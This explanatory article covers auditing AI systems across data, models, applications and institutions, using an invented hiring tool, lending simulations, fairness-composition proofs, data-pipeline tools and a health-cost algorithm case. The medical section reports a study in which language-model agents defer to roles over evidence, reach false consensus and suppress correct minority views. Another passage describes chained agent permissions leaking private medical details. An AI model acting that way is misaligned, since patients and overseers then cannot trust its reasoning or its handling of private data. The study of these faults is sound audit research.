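# Coordinated auditing of AI systems across data, models and institutions

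## What an AI audit examines

An AI audit systematically checks evidence about an AI system, or about an organisation that develops or uses one, against stated criteria. The auditor reports the outcome to someone who can act on it, such as a product manager, a customer, a regulator or the public. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, recommends videos or recognises faces. Company staff, consultants, lawyers, journalists, civil servants and academics all conduct audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

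Much of the formal vocabulary of auditing comes from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines criteria as the requirements against which evidence is compared, evidence as verifiable information relevant to those requirements, and a finding as the result of the comparison. Criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. When they come from a law or regulation, the auditor reports compliance or non-compliance.

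Changing an audit's criteria can reverse its finding on the same evidence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that auditors who lack a clear specification can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

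Most definitions add that the auditor must be independent. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an examination by a company's own employees as an audit only if those employees are separate from the engineers who built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call it an evaluation when a product team checks its own work. Danaé Metaxa, co-author of a 2026 book on the subject, describes AI audits more narrowly in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, as a way of probing a system's outputs without direct access to its internals. That definition excludes reviews of a company's training data or complaints procedure. The wider definition is more useful for a system with many parts, because an outsider cannot see most of them.

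### A hiring tool as an example

Suppose an employer buys a tool to screen job applications. The supplier's parser turns each CV into a structured record of jobs, dates and qualifications. A ranking model, which the supplier built on a general-purpose language model, then scores the records. A recruiter looks at the ranked list and decides whom to interview. The employer receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The groups could be men and women, or any other two groups that discrimination law protects. If the recruiter interviewed both groups at the same rate, four out of every five interviewees would come from group A.

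The case is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. It involves three organisations: the developer of the language model, the supplier and the employer. Each can inspect only some parts of the chain.

### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that policy documents often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The employer in the example would get something different from each.

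A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The supplier can use one to show that its model extracts job titles more accurately than a rival's. However, the score does not establish how accurate the model needs to be for this employer, and it measures only the model, not the parser or the recruiter. Developers can also tune a product to the test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner on the test bench than on the road. An auditor may well use a benchmark score alongside other evidence, such as logs, contracts and interviews.

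The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), describes an impact assessment as a way to anticipate a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection and other outcomes. The employer could write one before the tool scored any applicants. Audits usually take place once a system is in use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), although an auditor's results can also feed into an impact assessment.

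In certification, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard. The certifier may rely on an audit, but the customer may receive only the attestation, not the findings behind it. An audit can be done well even if it finds faults that need repair. A certificate for the supplier's product would not cover the employer's recruiters.

### Four layers and four properties

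The parts of a system that auditors examine fall into four layers.

The data pipeline consists of the steps that collect, label, join, filter and transform data before anyone trains or runs a model. In the hiring case, it includes the old CVs and hiring records the supplier used to train its ranking model, and the parser that prepares each new CV for scoring. The model layer consists of the ranking model and the language model it is built on. The application is the product the recruiter uses, with its ranked list, filters and default cut-off. The institution is the organisation that develops or uses the system, including its staff, procedures, incentives and handling of complaints. In the hiring case, both the supplier and the employer are institutions.

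Birhane and colleagues instead group products, models and algorithms together, because auditors test them in similar ways, and treat datasets separately. But separating the model from the product is useful in practice, because retraining a model does not correct a badly chosen cut-off on the recruiter's screen.

Auditors can examine four properties in each layer. Fairness concerns how outcomes and errors are distributed across groups. A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Explainability concerns whether people can learn why the system produced a given output. A stricter standard requires a faithful explanation, which identifies what actually drove the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Stability is how well outputs and audit findings hold up under small input changes, retraining, new data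 and the passage of time. Compliance means that the system and those responsible for it follow the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to them.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo independent assessment, from explainability, though people sometimes confuse the two. With enough inputs and outputs, an auditor could establish that a ranking model gives one group lower scores than another for equivalent CVs, even if nobody could say why.

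Crossing the layers with the properties gives sixteen cells. The grid below puts one question in each, all drawn from the hiring example.

| Layer | Fairness | Explainability | Stability | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data pipeline** | Does the parser lose or garble more CVs from group B than from group A? | Can the supplier trace each field in a record back to a line in the CV? | Does one CV produce the same record as a PDF and as a Word file? | Did the supplier have a legal right to train on the old CVs? |
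| **Model** | Do equally qualified applicants from the two groups receive similar scores? | Do the reasons given for a score name what in fact drove it? | Does the ranking hold when the supplier retrains the model? | Has the supplier tested and documented the model as the rules require? |
| **Application** | Does the default cut-off hide a larger share of group B than of group A? | Can a recruiter tell from the screen what a score does and does not measure? | Does the product shortlist the same people after a software update? | Does the product give applicants every notice that the law requires? |
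| **Institution** | Does the recruiter interview similar shares of the two groups? | Can the employer give a rejected applicant the true reason? | Would two recruiters with the same list choose the same people? | Does a named manager have the duty and the power to suspend the tool? |

These questions need very different evidence. Anyone with an account could answer the question about file formats by uploading the same CV in two formats. The question about interview rates requires the employer's records, and the question about reasons for a score may require a look inside the model. An auditor's level of access therefore limits which questions they can answer.

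A grid like this also omits some concerns, including security and whether high-scoring applicants turn out to be good employees. Bogen describes approaches ranging from open exploration of possible harms to measuring one harm with one metric. She argues that narrow questions are better at prompting specific repairs, but that organisations should not pursue them at the expense of broad inquiry, which can reveal problems nobody had thought to list.

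### Who audits, and when

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one. ISO calls internal audits first-party and divides external audits into second-party and third-party. The supplier's compliance team conducts a first-party audit when it reviews the ranking model. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when the employer inspects the supplier. Independent auditing bodies and government agencies carry out third-party audits.

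Internal auditors can usually see source code and training data and can get a fault repaired before release. But outsiders have less reason to believe them, and companies rarely publish the auditors' findings, as Verma and colleagues note. External auditors are more credible, but if they arrive after release, harm may spread before the fault is repaired.

Many writers call an audit external when a company hires a consultant to do it. Birhane and colleagues call it internal, because the auditor is under contract to the organisation it examines. They give the example of HireVue, a recruitment software company that commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessment tools and set the scope of the audit itself. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, and critics accused the company of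 misrepresenting ORCAA's conclusions. It therefore helps to know who set the scope of a commissioned audit as well as who carried it out.

Audits also differ in timing. Before release, the supplier can run its tool on past or invented CVs and look for rare but serious failures. It cannot yet observe how recruiters will use the scores. An audit can also take place during a limited trial, while engineers are still changing the design. An audit after release can draw on what the system and its users did.

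A one-off audit describes a system on one date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. They write about the companies that build the most capable AI models, but an employer faces the same problem when a supplier updates its ranking model every month.

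ISO defines a combined audit as one that examines two or more management systems together, such as quality and environmental management, and a joint audit as one that two or more auditing organisations carry out together. Both terms apply to audits of a single organisation. The hiring tool involves three organisations, so neither term covers an audit that follows an application from the supplier's parser to the employer's interview.

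### From bias tests to audits of several layers

The first AI audits tested single products from the outside. Social scientists had long used a similar method on people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés sent in response to job advertisements drew 50% more callbacks when they had white-sounding names than when similar ones had Black-sounding names. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) calls this kind of test a bias audit and distinguishes it from the business and compliance audit, which grew out of financial auditing. ProPublica's work on COMPAS was a bias audit, as was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

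The second tradition entered AI development with *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which set out a framework for auditing a system from inside the company, from first plans to release. An internal team could therefore question a decision about data or purpose before it was built into a product. The framework's stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection, and the documents from each stage together make up the audit report. Later proposals broadened the scope of audits, including a three-layered blueprint from 2023 that combines audits of governance, models and applications. Brundage and colleagues now want auditors to assess a developer's software, hardware and governance practices together. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on an advanced model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model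 too. This could apply to the supplier of the hiring tool, which uses another company's language model.

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from the field's first years, 2018 to 2022, and compared them with the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and government bodies. They found that only some of the studies led to accountability, meaning consequences such as a redesign, a product recall or a new rule. They did not give a percentage, and the effects of an academic audit are seldom visible when it is published. *Gender Shades*, for example, led to improvements in the products it tested. Journalists could show the most results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that barred Facebook from using one of its audience-targeting tools for housing advertisements.

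The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of the abstracts of product and model audits and in 9% of those of data audits. These figures reflect what researchers chose to stress, so they are weaker evidence than a count of outcomes would be. An audit's goal, target and scope, and how the auditor communicated the result, seemed to matter more than whether the auditor was internal or external or whether the audit came before or after release. Audits that named a particular product and made particular demands were more likely to get a response. Very few of the academic studies examined a whole system together with the people around it. The abstracts included only fifteen such studies, which the survey calls ecosystem audits, and analyses of several interacting AI systems were extremely rare.

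## Why parts that pass can form a system that fails

Suppose the ranking tool in the hiring example sends 50% of group A's applicants to the recruiter and 42% of group B's. The impact ratio for this stage is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84. The recruiter then interviews 60% of the remaining applicants from group A and 50% of those from group B, a ratio of 0.83. An auditor who accepts any ratio of 0.8 or more would pass both stages, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.70.

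| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Passed by the ranking tool | 4,000 (50%) | 840 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Interviewed, as a share of those passed | 2,400 (60%) | 420 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Interviewed, as a share of all applicants | 2,400 (30%) | 420 (21%) | 0.70 |

A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage, so the ratios between groups' rates multiply too. Ratios of 0.84 and 0.83 at two stages give 0.70 overall. If every stage favours the same group, two stages with ratios of 0.8 give 0.64 and three give 0.51. An employer who tested two stages separately would have to require a ratio of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) at each to be sure of 0.8 overall.

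The 0.8 threshold, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a heuristic that practitioners use because exact parity is rarely feasible. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law, and the agency that enforces that law has proposed rescinding them. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep checking their selection rates. The ratios multiply regardless of which threshold an auditor chooses.

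### When fairness carries over from the parts to the whole

Computer scientists study this problem as fairness under composition. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, worked mainly with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. Let D(u, v) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much two people, u and v, differ in the respects that matter for a task. Let p<sub>u</sub> and p<sub>v</sub> be their probabilities of a favourable decision. The procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

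|p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>v</sub>| ≤ D(u, v).

Two equally suitable people have a distance of 0, so their chances must be identical. Someone has to choose the distance measure, and people may well disagree about it.

Dwork and Ilvento considered two advertisers, one offering jobs and one selling household goods, who compete for a single space on a web page. They proved that each advertiser can choose its audience fairly and the combined result can still be unfair, whatever rule decides who gets the space. For example, suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The household goods advertiser, which wins whenever both bid, bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more likely to buy. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2,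 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Fairness can also break down when several organisations make the same kind of decision. Suppose that two students are 0.1 apart in ability, and that every college admits the stronger with probability 0.3 and the weaker with probability 0.2. Each college is fair in the sense that the gap between the students' chances is no larger than the gap in their ability. If both students apply to the same five colleges, which decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 0.83 and 0.67. That gap is 0.16, which is larger than the gap in ability. With ten colleges it shrinks to 0.08, because both students are likely to get in somewhere.

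Dwork and Ilvento also identified conditions under which fair parts form a fair whole. If a set of colleges is fair as a whole, adding another fair college keeps it fair, provided that the set and the new college each give every student at least an even chance of an offer. In the advertising example, the web platform could first pick one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. This keeps both tasks fair and requires no cooperation between the advertisers, but fewer people see an advertisement.

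In hiring, only people who pass one stage reach the next. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied this arrangement with a different criterion, equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified people from each group succeed. They proved that the stage ratios also multiply under this criterion, given three assumptions: nobody is hired without an interview, the hiring stage is fair to the qualified people who reach it, and the interview stage is fair to people qualified for the job itself, rather than to people with good CVs.

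That last assumption often fails. Suppose 100 people in each group would do a job well, but only 80 in group A and 60 in group B have CVs that show it, perhaps because fewer people in group B had help writing one. The employer interviews everyone with a good CV and hires every suitable person it interviews. Each stage treats the two groups equally among the people it counts as qualified, but the employer still hires 80 suitable people from group A and 60 from group B, a ratio of 0.75.

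A later stage can do even more damage if it compares people with those around them. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that picks project teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. The company could give everyone the same chance of joining a team but nearly always place minority candidates beside a more qualified majority colleague. The minority candidates would then rarely be promoted, even though the promotion stage compared teammates fairly. This could happen without malice, for example if the company wanted every minority employee to have a mentor on the team. Dwork and colleagues proved that the unfairness of such a pipeline can be arbitrarily large even with two stages.

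They propose designing the selection stage so that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. The designers of that stage do not need to know exactly how the company will later score people, but they need a description of the scoring rules it might use, so those responsible for the two stages must share some information. *From Models to Systems* (2024) extends this work to recommender systems, in which one stage retrieves a pool of candidate items and another decides what to show. The retrieval stage can limit the fairness of the whole system when its objectives differ from those of the next stage.

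### Lending decisions that pass every local check

In the hiring example, the auditor applies the same measure to each stage and to the whole system. A system can also fail because the local checks measure something other than the outcome that matters. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) constructs such a case for lending. All three authors work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander.

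They begin with two groups of loan applicants whose true creditworthiness has the same distribution. Members of one group have thin files, meaning short or sparse credit records, so the lender's estimates for them are less certain. Let s be the uncertainty of an estimate, which is larger for the thin-file group. Each scoring component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, μ, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

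score = μ − λs + ε.

Here λ is a positive number that sets how cautious the component is, and ε is random error that averages to zero. The component approves every applicant whose score reaches its threshold.

The local check confirms that applicants with the same score in the same context get the same decision. They always do, because the component applies one threshold to everybody. But the larger penalty lowers the thin-file group's scores. Suppose that the lender correctly estimates the creditworthiness of two applicants at 0.60, that λ is 0.3, and that s is 0.30 for the first applicant and 0.65 for the second, who has a thin file. Leaving random error aside, their scores are 0.51 and 0.405. With a threshold of 0.45, the lender approves the first and rejects the second. Across many applicants, the two groups' approval rates diverge, and the gap can exceed any limit the lender has set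 for its lending as a whole, even though every component has passed its check on every decision.

A single component would be enough to produce this result, so the counterexample depends more on the weakness of the local check than on any interaction between components. A check that compared approval rates by group could detect the gap in one component.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 interacting credit components over 400 steps, repeating the simulation with 20 random seeds. The two groups were again equally creditworthy, with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65. All the components adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses on the loan portfolio. The limit on the difference between the groups' approval rates was 0.05, but the difference grew from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the limit, without a single violation of the local check.

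They then added a control that monitored the approval gap across the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the control reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

The containment is idealised, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated control has direct access to the gap, whereas a real lender would face delays and unreliable records of who belongs to which group. The simulation also leaves out the cost to the business. Its components are simple formulas rather than language models, and it uses no field data. The settings make the components more cautious, on average, at every step, so a widening gap is partly built in. The simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism but cannot show how often lenders encounter it or how large the effect would be. The same limits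 apply to the paper's second simulation, which tests a monitor for drift in behaviour.

### Feedback, permissions and missing responsibility

Shared signals can cause problems even when organisations never communicate. If many employers bought the same ranking tool, an applicant whose CV it misread could be rejected by all of them, though each employer would see only its own rejection.

Feedback arises when a decision changes the evidence for later ones. Bower and colleagues give the example of a mortgage lender that relies on an applicant's credit score, which reflects earlier lending decisions. In the hiring case, the supplier might retrain its model on records of who got an interview. If fewer people from group B were interviewed, the new records would contain fewer successful examples from that group, and the retrained model might rank its members even lower. An auditor would have to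 compare successive versions of the model to detect this.

Permissions can also chain together. Suppose the employer uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to arrange interviews. One agent is allowed to read applicants' requests for disability adjustments and send summaries to other agents. Another cannot read the requests but is allowed to email recruiters. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let private medical details reach recruiters who have no right to see them. An auditor who reviewed the agents one at a time could miss this.

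Finally, nobody may be responsible for an outcome. The supplier can point to a ratio of 0.84 and the recruiter's manager to one of 0.83, and neither has to account for the combined ratio of 0.70. Responsibility is even harder to assign if recruiters sometimes override the ranking. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a proof about responsibility gaps, which are outcomes for which no individual agent is responsible. Deciding whether a sequential decision procedure is free of these gaps is "Π<sub>3</sub>-complete", so no efficient general method is known. They conclude that organisations should assign responsibility in advance instead of relying on exhaustive verification. The result concerns decision procedures in general, and an auditor could still check a chain as short as the hiring one by hand.

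### Medical AI agents that agree too easily

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines real systems, using test questions rather than patients. In each system, several language models take the roles of medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. The hope is that they will catch one another's mistakes, as a good clinical team does.

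The researchers collected 3,600 logs of such discussions and identified ten recurring faults by reading 720 of them closely. Two clinical experts independently labelled another 360 logs and found no faults missing from the list. They agreed with each other fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then ran an AI agent as an auditor alongside 14,400 cases, where it observed the discussions without changing them. The cases covered six system designs, six datasets of medical text and images, and four language model settings for each type of data.

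| Stage | Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the case | Stating facts or visual details that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| | Ignoring or misreading the type of input, such as an image | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.4% |
| | Failing to use the specialist knowledge the role calls for | 42.7% |
| | Assigning a role that does not fit the case | 22.7% |
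| | Leaving conflicts unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final decision | Deferring to an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| | Contradicting an earlier position | 18.5% |
| | Overlooking contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
| | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.1% |

Deference to authority grew as the discussion went on, appearing in 35.3% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 68.8% of third attempts. Some teams were more accurate than a single model working alone, but many were less accurate when the single model was already strong.

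The individual percentages are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the auditor's positive judgements and 200 of its negative ones. The auditor had missed only six faults, but in 48 of the positive cases, about a quarter, most of the experts saw no fault. The most common fault is also hard to interpret, because an agent that repeats a correct view may do no harm, and a fault found in nearly every case is little help in predicting which answers will be wrong. The smaller figure for suppressed minority views is more troubling, because in those cases an agent had the right answer and the group discarded it.

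### What researchers measure

Most published tests would not detect problems of this kind. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 257 papers and extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a measure can fall into several categories.

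*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that examine how AI systems fit together, cites the original study of 791 measures for the figure that only 3% target the full system. The study's counts imply about 22 measures, or 2.8%, so the figure is sound. But 15 of those 22 concern sustainability, such as a system's total energy consumption. Only roughly seven measures, fewer than 1% of the total, test a whole system for anything else.

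Fairness research is especially concentrated, with 87.5% of its 367 measures assessing the model or its output. Only 26.9% of all the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers empirically tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Their database search ended in August 2023, before AI agents came into wide use, and a count of measures in academic papers does not show what auditors do in practice. Still, auditors will find few tests of a whole system in the literature.

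### Whether one test of the outcome would be enough

If separate tests can mislead, an employer might reasonably skip them and measure only the final result. Applicants care whether they get an interview, not which stage rejected them, and in the hiring example a single comparison of interview rates reveals the ratio of 0.70. Separate component tests cannot fully replace testing the whole system, and Davis and colleagues note that the aerospace industry tests the whole system for system-level faults.

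However, an overall test does not show where the fault lies. Here the ranking tool and the recruiter both contribute to the ratio of 0.70, but either one alone could produce the same ratio. The employer might need to retrain its recruiters if they caused the gap, or change its supplier if the tool did.

Faults can also cancel out. Suppose the tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and the recruiter then interviews 42% of the remaining applicants from group A and 60% of those from group B. Both groups end up with an interview rate of 21%, but the tool may still have rejected strong applicants from group B, and the recruiter cannot interview them. If the employer later replaced the recruiter with one who treated both groups equally, the disparity would reappear.

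The choice of groups to compare also matters. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that reaches too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. The advertiser responds by bidding more for women in general. In a pool of 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 40 of the women might be mothers. If the advertisement reaches 60 of the men and all 60 women without children, it reaches men and women at equal rates but reaches no mothers. The advertiser may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

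An average over everyone who enters a process can also hide what happens to those who get further. Dwork and colleagues consider two similar job candidates, Alice and Bob, who have the same chance of being hired but different chances of promotion. Suppose that the distance between them is 0.1, so their chances may differ by at most 0.1. Each has a 10% chance of being hired, and once hired, Alice would have a 90% chance of promotion and Bob a 10% chance. Measured from the start, their chances of being both hired and promoted are 9% and 1%. That difference of 0.08 is within the limit, but the difference in their chances of promotion once hired is 0.8. An auditor has to decide whether to judge the process from the application or from the job offer, and the two can give opposite findings.

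Some harms do not show up in the measured outcome. Interview rates could be equal even if the supplier had trained its model on CVs it had no right to use, or the employer was giving rejected applicants false reasons. The medical study also argues against judging AI teams only by their final answers, because a team can reach the right answer by deferring to a senior role without checking the evidence.

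Dwork and colleagues add a practical objection to approving a pipeline only as a single unit. Employers often need to change how they select or pay people, and a change to any stage puts the whole approval in question. The employer in the example could instead record how many applicants from each group enter and leave every stage. It could then calculate the overall ratio and each stage's contribution to it, but only if the supplier shared its counts, including those for applicants the recruiter never saw.

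## Auditing the data pipeline

The employer in the hiring example has to start before the ranking model exists if it wants to count who enters and leaves every stage. The supplier's staff decided which old CVs and hiring records to keep, how to join them and what the model should learn to predict. To check those decisions, an auditor needs the data's lineage, which is a record of where each piece of data came from and how each step changed it.

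Lineage lets the auditor follow records in both directions. Tracing a sample of original CVs forward shows which ones never reached the training data. Tracing training rows back to their origin exposes rows without a proper source, such as duplicates. The forward trace is easy to neglect, but it is needed because a sample drawn only from the finished data cannot include anyone whom an earlier step removed.

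### From collection to training

| Step | What the auditor asks for | Test | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sources, dates and permissions for the old CVs | Compare each group's share with its share of everyone who applied | The supplier has records from only some employers or years |
| Labelling | The definition of a successful applicant, and any instructions to reviewers | Ask a second reviewer to label a sample blind, then compare disagreements by group | Reviewers judged similar CVs differently |
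| Joining | The fields that link CVs to hiring records | Compare match rates by group | People who changed their name or email address drop out |
| Filtering | Every rule for removing records, with the reason for it | Compare removal rates by group | A rule removes far more of one group |
| Transformation | The code that parses CVs, fills in blanks and turns text into numbers | Compare sampled records before and after | The code garbles some records or fills blanks with wrong values |
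| Training | Lists of the records for training and for testing | Search for the same applicant in both lists | The model's test results look better than they should |

Some of these faults change the data without removing anyone. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 old applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 400 people in each group left the question about group membership blank. A common way to fill a blank is to insert the most frequent answer, which here is group A. The file would then list 8,400 people in group A and 1,600 in group B, and every later comparison between the groups would count 400 members of group B as members of group A.

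*Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (Grafberger, Groth and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtle fault in a program that predicts which patients will have serious complications. The program converts each patient's surname into a list of numbers by looking it up in a ready-made table. The table may have no entry for rare non-Western names, which could make the model less accurate for patients with those names.

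### What a filter removes

Now suppose the supplier drops every applicant with a gap in their employment history. The rule doesn't use group membership, but it removes 10% of group A and 30% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B took time off to care for relatives.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% |
| Removed | 800 | 600 | 42.9% |
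| After the filter | 7,200 | 1,400 | 16.3% |

No test on the cleaned data can detect this, because a supplier that started with 7,200 applicants from group A and 1,400 from group B, and removed nobody, could have an identical file. The auditor therefore needs the counts from before the filter.

Testing the model does not help either if the supplier takes its test records from the filtered data, because neither the training data nor the test data would contain anyone with an employment gap. The measured accuracy would apply only to people without one. Giving group B's remaining records more weight could bring the group back up to 20% of the total, but it would not restore the records of the 600 people with gaps, so the model would still have no examples of such applicants to learn from.

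If the supplier also runs the filter on new applicants, the filter skews selection too. The groups pass it at rates of 70% and 90%, a ratio of 0.78. If the ranking tool then passes the remaining applicants at the earlier ratio of 0.84, the combined ratio is 0.65. An auditor who starts counting at the ranking tool would still find 0.84.

Faulty filters can go unnoticed for a long time. A practitioner quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled discovering after a few months that "one of our filters excluded a quarter of our [data]". Teams often have the information needed to find such a fault, because they keep old versions of their code and settings. But these records are usually disconnected from the tools that monitor the system, so people check them only if they already suspect a problem.

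### Tools that inspect the preparation code

Software can do part of this work. Grafberger and colleagues built mlinspect, a library that inspects data preparation code written in Python. When a data scientist runs code through it, mlinspect replaces common functions with versions that also record their inputs and outputs. It uses these records to draw a graph of the pipeline, whose nodes are operations such as joins and filters. It also attaches group membership to each row, so it can still count the groups after the code deletes the column that identifies them.

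The library then compares each group's share before and after every operation:

change = (share after − share before) / share before.

In the paper's example, a filter by county reduces one age group from 50% of the data to 33%, a change of −0.34. This exceeds the threshold of −0.3, so the library warns the user. The employment-gap filter reduces group B's share from 20% to 16.3%, a change of −0.19, and would pass. Three filters in a row with the same removal rates would reduce the share to 10.5%, roughly half the original, without triggering a warning. An auditor should therefore also compare the first file with the last, and check removal rates as well as shares. The library has a separate check for removal rates, where the difference between 30% for group B and 10% for everyone else is hard to overlook.

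Grafberger and colleagues tested mlinspect on up to a million rows and found that the extra running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. At a million rows, the operations they tested took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long as normal in an experimental faster version. They also planted faults in two pipelines and asked six experts to find them, and all six succeeded within half an hour. This is encouraging, but the experts came from the researchers' own professional networks and had just watched a demonstration of a similar fault, and there was no comparison group working without the tool. The study did not measure how many faults mlinspect catches in ordinary commercial code, or how many false alarms it raises.

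The library also skips operations it does not recognise, and it needs data on group membership, which many suppliers do not record. It cannot detect anything that happened before the first file. If an employer deleted some applications before sending the rest to the supplier, the graph would include only the applications that were sent.

One of the six experts asked for a way to detect bias that builds up over several operations. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, identifies the same weakness and describes later tools. One of these, mlwhatif, creates variants of a pipeline, runs them and compares the results. The supplier could use it to train the ranking model with and without the employment-gap filter and see how the filter affects accuracy and fairness. This comparison is useful because a change in group shares is not always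 a fault. Removing duplicate applications, for example, might legitimately change them. Grafberger also proposes "shadow pipelines", still only planned in 2024, which are hidden variants that would run while a data scientist writes code and suggest improvements.

*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a way to trace data in finer detail. The method follows whole records and stores enough information to work out the history of individual cells. In the hiring case, an auditor could use it to investigate how an applicant's employment dates changed in the pipeline while the applicant's row remained in the dataset.

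### Choosing what the model predicts

A pipeline can preserve every record and still produce a model that predicts the wrong outcome. Someone has to choose that outcome, called the label. The supplier wants to identify people who would do the job well, but its records show only whom recruiters interviewed. A model that predicted interviews perfectly would reproduce the recruiters' preferences, and a test against actual interviews would find no errors.

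In a well-known case from American health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The product used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for the extra-care programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

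The researchers obtained scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They checked the scores for calibration, the measure that the developer of COMPAS had cited in its defence. For a score R and an outcome Y, it requires that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Here E stands for the average. When Y was cost, the two sides were close. When Y was health, they were not.

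| Outcome at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

This is because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues link the difference to barriers such as transport, childcare and mistrust of doctors. It distorts the score because the same predicted cost can correspond to different levels of illness. If each condition led to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,600 in another, a correct prediction of $8,000 would correspond to four conditions in the first group and five in the second. More accurate cost predictions would not close that gap.

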